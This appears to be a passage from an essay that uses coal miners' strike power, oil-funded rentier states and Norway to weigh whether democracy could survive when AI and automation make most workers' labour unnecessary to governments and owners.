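Coal miners may once have had even more power than dockworkers. Mitchell (2009) argues in *Carbon democracy* that miners' ability to cut off energy helped bring about mass democracy in industrial countries, and that oil later weakened this kind of power.

Coal came from a few regions and traveled by rail and canal through a few main junctions. Many workers were concentrated at those junctions, and by stopping work they could cut off fuel to factories, trains and homes. Miners also worked underground in pairs, with little supervision, and usually decided where to cut. They often went on strike to defend this independence. Gig drivers have much less independence, since every trip passes through the platform's software.

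Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average for workers in major industries. After miners' strikes in Germany in 1889, Kaiser Wilhelm II dropped Bismarck's hard line and supported labor reforms. By the 1920s, alliances of miners, dockers and railway workers could threaten a whole country's energy supply. Mitchell thinks this threat helped push industrialists and their political allies to accept welfare programs and universal suffrage, which they hoped would weaken the workers' movement.

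Workers found it harder to stop the supply of oil than coal. Underground pressure brings oil to the surface, so producing the same amount of energy takes fewer workers, and they work above ground where managers can watch them. Pipelines replaced railways, and tankers could change course if a strike closed one source of supply. Mitchell compares the coal network to a tree with one trunk, and the oil network to an electrical grid in which energy can flow around a blockage.

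He also argues that some of this was deliberate. After the Second World War, American planners put scarce steel and Marshall Plan money into a pipeline from Saudi Arabia to the Mediterranean. They justified this partly by the need to reduce the political power of Europe's miners. If he is right, employers and governments may replace workers because those workers are powerful, even when the savings alone would not justify it.

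Oil workers still had some leverage. During a 1948 uprising in Iraq, strikers shut down a pumping station that supplied fuel to other stations along the pipelines. They held it for two weeks, until the company surrounded it with machine guns and armored cars and cut off their food. The strikers then set out to march 250 kilometers to Baghdad, but the police trapped them on the way. A few workers at a critical point can stop a whole system, but they are easy to surround. The people who keep robotaxis running could have a milder version of this problem.

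Historians have disputed Mitchell's account. In *More and More and More*, Jean-Baptiste Fressoz argues that Mitchell compares coal and oil at different points in their histories and neglects the international coal trade, which was still larger than the oil trade in the 1950s. According to Dunlap's review (2025), Fressoz thinks miners lost to "the army, redundancies and foreign coal", and that Mitchell projects Margaret Thatcher's defeat of the British miners in the 1980s onto earlier decades.

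Fressoz also points out that the world never replaced coal with oil and now burns more of both than ever. China burns about 15 times as much coal as Britain did at its peak. Pirani (2025), in another review, concludes that if there was no switch from coal to oil, it makes no sense to say the switch changed workers' political power. This goes too far, because a Welsh miner could lose leverage when British factories had other sources of energy, however much coal China later burned.

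The point about foreign coal is a stronger objection. If British or French buyers could import coal, their own miners had lost partly to miners in other countries, and the world still needed miners. The coal case would then be less like machines or oil making labor unnecessary and more like a platform finding other drivers during a strike.

Being needed did not always bring miners political rights either. The historian Victor Seow studied Fushun, in northeast China, which once had the largest coal mine in East Asia. He told Nicholasen, in *The Geopolitics of Energy*, that Japanese engineers dug an open pit there partly to depend less on Chinese workers, whom they considered unreliable. But the mine needed more workers as output targets rose. The work was dangerous, and the miners did not gain democracy under Japanese managers or later Chinese governments. In the magazine Jadaliyya, the historian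 On Barak describes something similar in the Middle East, where British coal was more closely tied to rivalry between empires than to labor politics.

Mitchell warns that forms of energy do not determine "modes of politics", but Labban (2013), who quotes the warning in *Book Review*, thinks Mitchell argues the opposite in most of the book. The thesis that coal leads to democracy is easier to defend in a weaker form. Miners could stop the coal supply, and in countries where they could organize, this leverage helped them win political rights.

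The history of coal mining is closer than gig work to what Kulveit and colleagues say about the state, because it connects workers' usefulness with the vote. It is weaker evidence about whether the vote would survive the loss of that usefulness. Western European countries kept universal suffrage and their welfare systems after miners lost their power, but they still needed nearly everyone else's work.

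### Governments that live on oil

Rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue, need few workers to earn it. Mitchell quotes a Lebanese official who complained in the 1940s that one cotton mill in Tripoli employed four times as many people as the oil company's terminal and refinery there. A ruler with this income can keep taxes low, buy support with jobs and public spending, and pay for the police. In theory, this leaves citizens with less power to demand a say in government.

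Many studies have found that dictatorships with more oil are less likely to become democracies. But countries with oil may also differ from other countries in ways, such as their history or neighbors, that could explain why they stay undemocratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, therefore looked at how each country changed over time, using data going back to 1800. It found no sign that resource wealth held back democracy.

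Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the years before the late 1970s. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers. When Andersen and Ross raised the threshold for counting as an oil producer from $100 to $500 of oil per person, the ratio rose to five to one.

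Haber and Menaldo had also examined 53 countries that relied on natural resources. They found that most became more democratic, and concluded that at most eight might have suffered politically from their resources. Andersen and Ross reply that countries without oil also became more democratic, and made much more progress. Oil could therefore have slowed democratization even in countries that became more democratic.

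Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Then governments nationalized the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts, and the money began to go to rulers. This explanation fits the timing, but other things also changed in those years, including the price of oil and the spread of democracy elsewhere.

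Oil took few workers to produce before 1970 as well, yet oil producers then were no slower than other countries to become democracies. If the explanation is right, the trouble seems to have come more from governments getting a large income that did not depend on their citizens than from oil production needing few workers. A similar problem could arise with AI if governments came to live on taxes from it. *Position* proposes a tax on each use of an AI model, and supporters of the tax hope it would protect citizens from losing influence. Consumers would pay the tax, so the state would still depend on their having money to spend, but much less on their having work.

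These findings also mostly concern dictatorships that stay dictatorships. Ross (2013) concludes in a review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. That does not mean it turns democracies into dictatorships. The United States and Canada were among the eleven countries that already produced significant amounts of oil in 1960, and both stayed democratic.

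Oil states are a better guide than gig work to how a government behaves when it can pay its bills without most people's labor. Gig platforms earn nothing when nobody drives or delivers. But even the richest oil states need soldiers, police officers, officials and some oil workers. In July 1956, Saudi oil workers held a general strike and demanded a constitution and the right to form unions. Their American-owned employer, Aramco, identified the leaders to the Saudi security forces, and the government imprisoned or deported them. The government could ignore the demands partly because its security forces were willing to arrest the strikers. A government with automated policing would not need people willing to make arrests.

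### Norway

Norway is rich in oil and is one of the world's most stable democracies. Van der Ploeg's (2011) survey of the economic research, *Natural Resources*, treats Norway and Botswana as successes that any theory of a resource curse has to explain.

Norway does not contradict Andersen and Ross's result, because it was a democracy long before companies found oil under the North Sea in the late 1960s, so oil could not have delayed its transition. But Norway is harder to explain for anyone who thinks governments respond to citizens only because they need citizens' money. When the oil income arrived, the country already had voters, parties, courts and unions to decide how to use it.

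Norway's institutions survived its oil wealth, which is encouraging because AI would also reach many countries that are already democracies. But the Norwegian government still needed its citizens much more than the Saudi government needed its own. Most Norwegian adults work outside the oil industry and pay taxes, and the country drafts some of them into its army. Its institutions may have survived because they were strong, or because the state never stopped needing its people. Both explanations fit Norway, so its experience doesn't show whether strong institutions would survive in a country where machines do nearly all the work.

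### Whether automation would remove the conditions for democracy

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thinks democracy will probably become less common over the next few centuries. Nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years, and democracy became common only in the last two hundred. Social trends of that length have reversed before. Democracy in ancient Greece lasted a few centuries, and European witch-hunting rose and faded in about two. But Christianity and Islam have kept spreading for much longer, and Garfinkel doesn't count how often such trends last and how often they reverse. The long history of dictatorship is a reason not to take democracy for granted, but we can't learn much from it about how likely democracy is to end.

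His second argument looks at why democracy spread. He relies on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites give up power when they have less to fear from voters and more to fear from refusing them. Industrialization changed both sides of that calculation:

- A landowner could lose everything if voters divided up his fields. A factory is harder to divide without ruining it, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere.
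- Factory owners benefited from educated workers, so they had less reason to object to taxes that paid for schools.
- People in cities could organize more easily, and mass armies depended on men who could refuse to serve.

Garfinkel expects full automation to reverse much of this. If most people lived on welfare payments, they might demand a larger share from the owners of machines, and redistributing income would be less disruptive than dividing factories. Owners would no longer profit from other people's education and would have less to fear from strikes, draft resistance and protests. He calls the period between industrialization and automation a valley in which democracy can flourish.

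Arguments about leverage in gig work largely leave out elites' fear of voters. Drivers want higher pay and fairer treatment, which would cost platforms some of their profits, but they can rarely vote the owners' wealth away. In Garfinkel's account, people who have stopped working are less useful to owners and may also threaten them more as voters. Owners would then have more reason to weaken elections, and fewer people could stop them.

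He admits that the theory leaves many historical cases unexplained and neglects culture. It is also better at explaining why elites accept democracy than why they would abolish an existing one. People who try to take away the vote have to defeat courts, parties and habits that did not exist when earlier elites were deciding whether to grant it. Norway suggests that these institutions and habits can withstand a large income from oil, but Norwegians never lost the other kinds of influence that Garfinkel expects automation to remove.

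Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, is less pessimistic about rich democracies. He agrees that AI could increase inequality and social tension there, but thinks economic growth and the ability of democratic governments to respond could soften the damage. This seems reasonable while most people still work and pay taxes. After that, his argument depends on whether governments would still have a reason to respond, which Garfinkel doubts.
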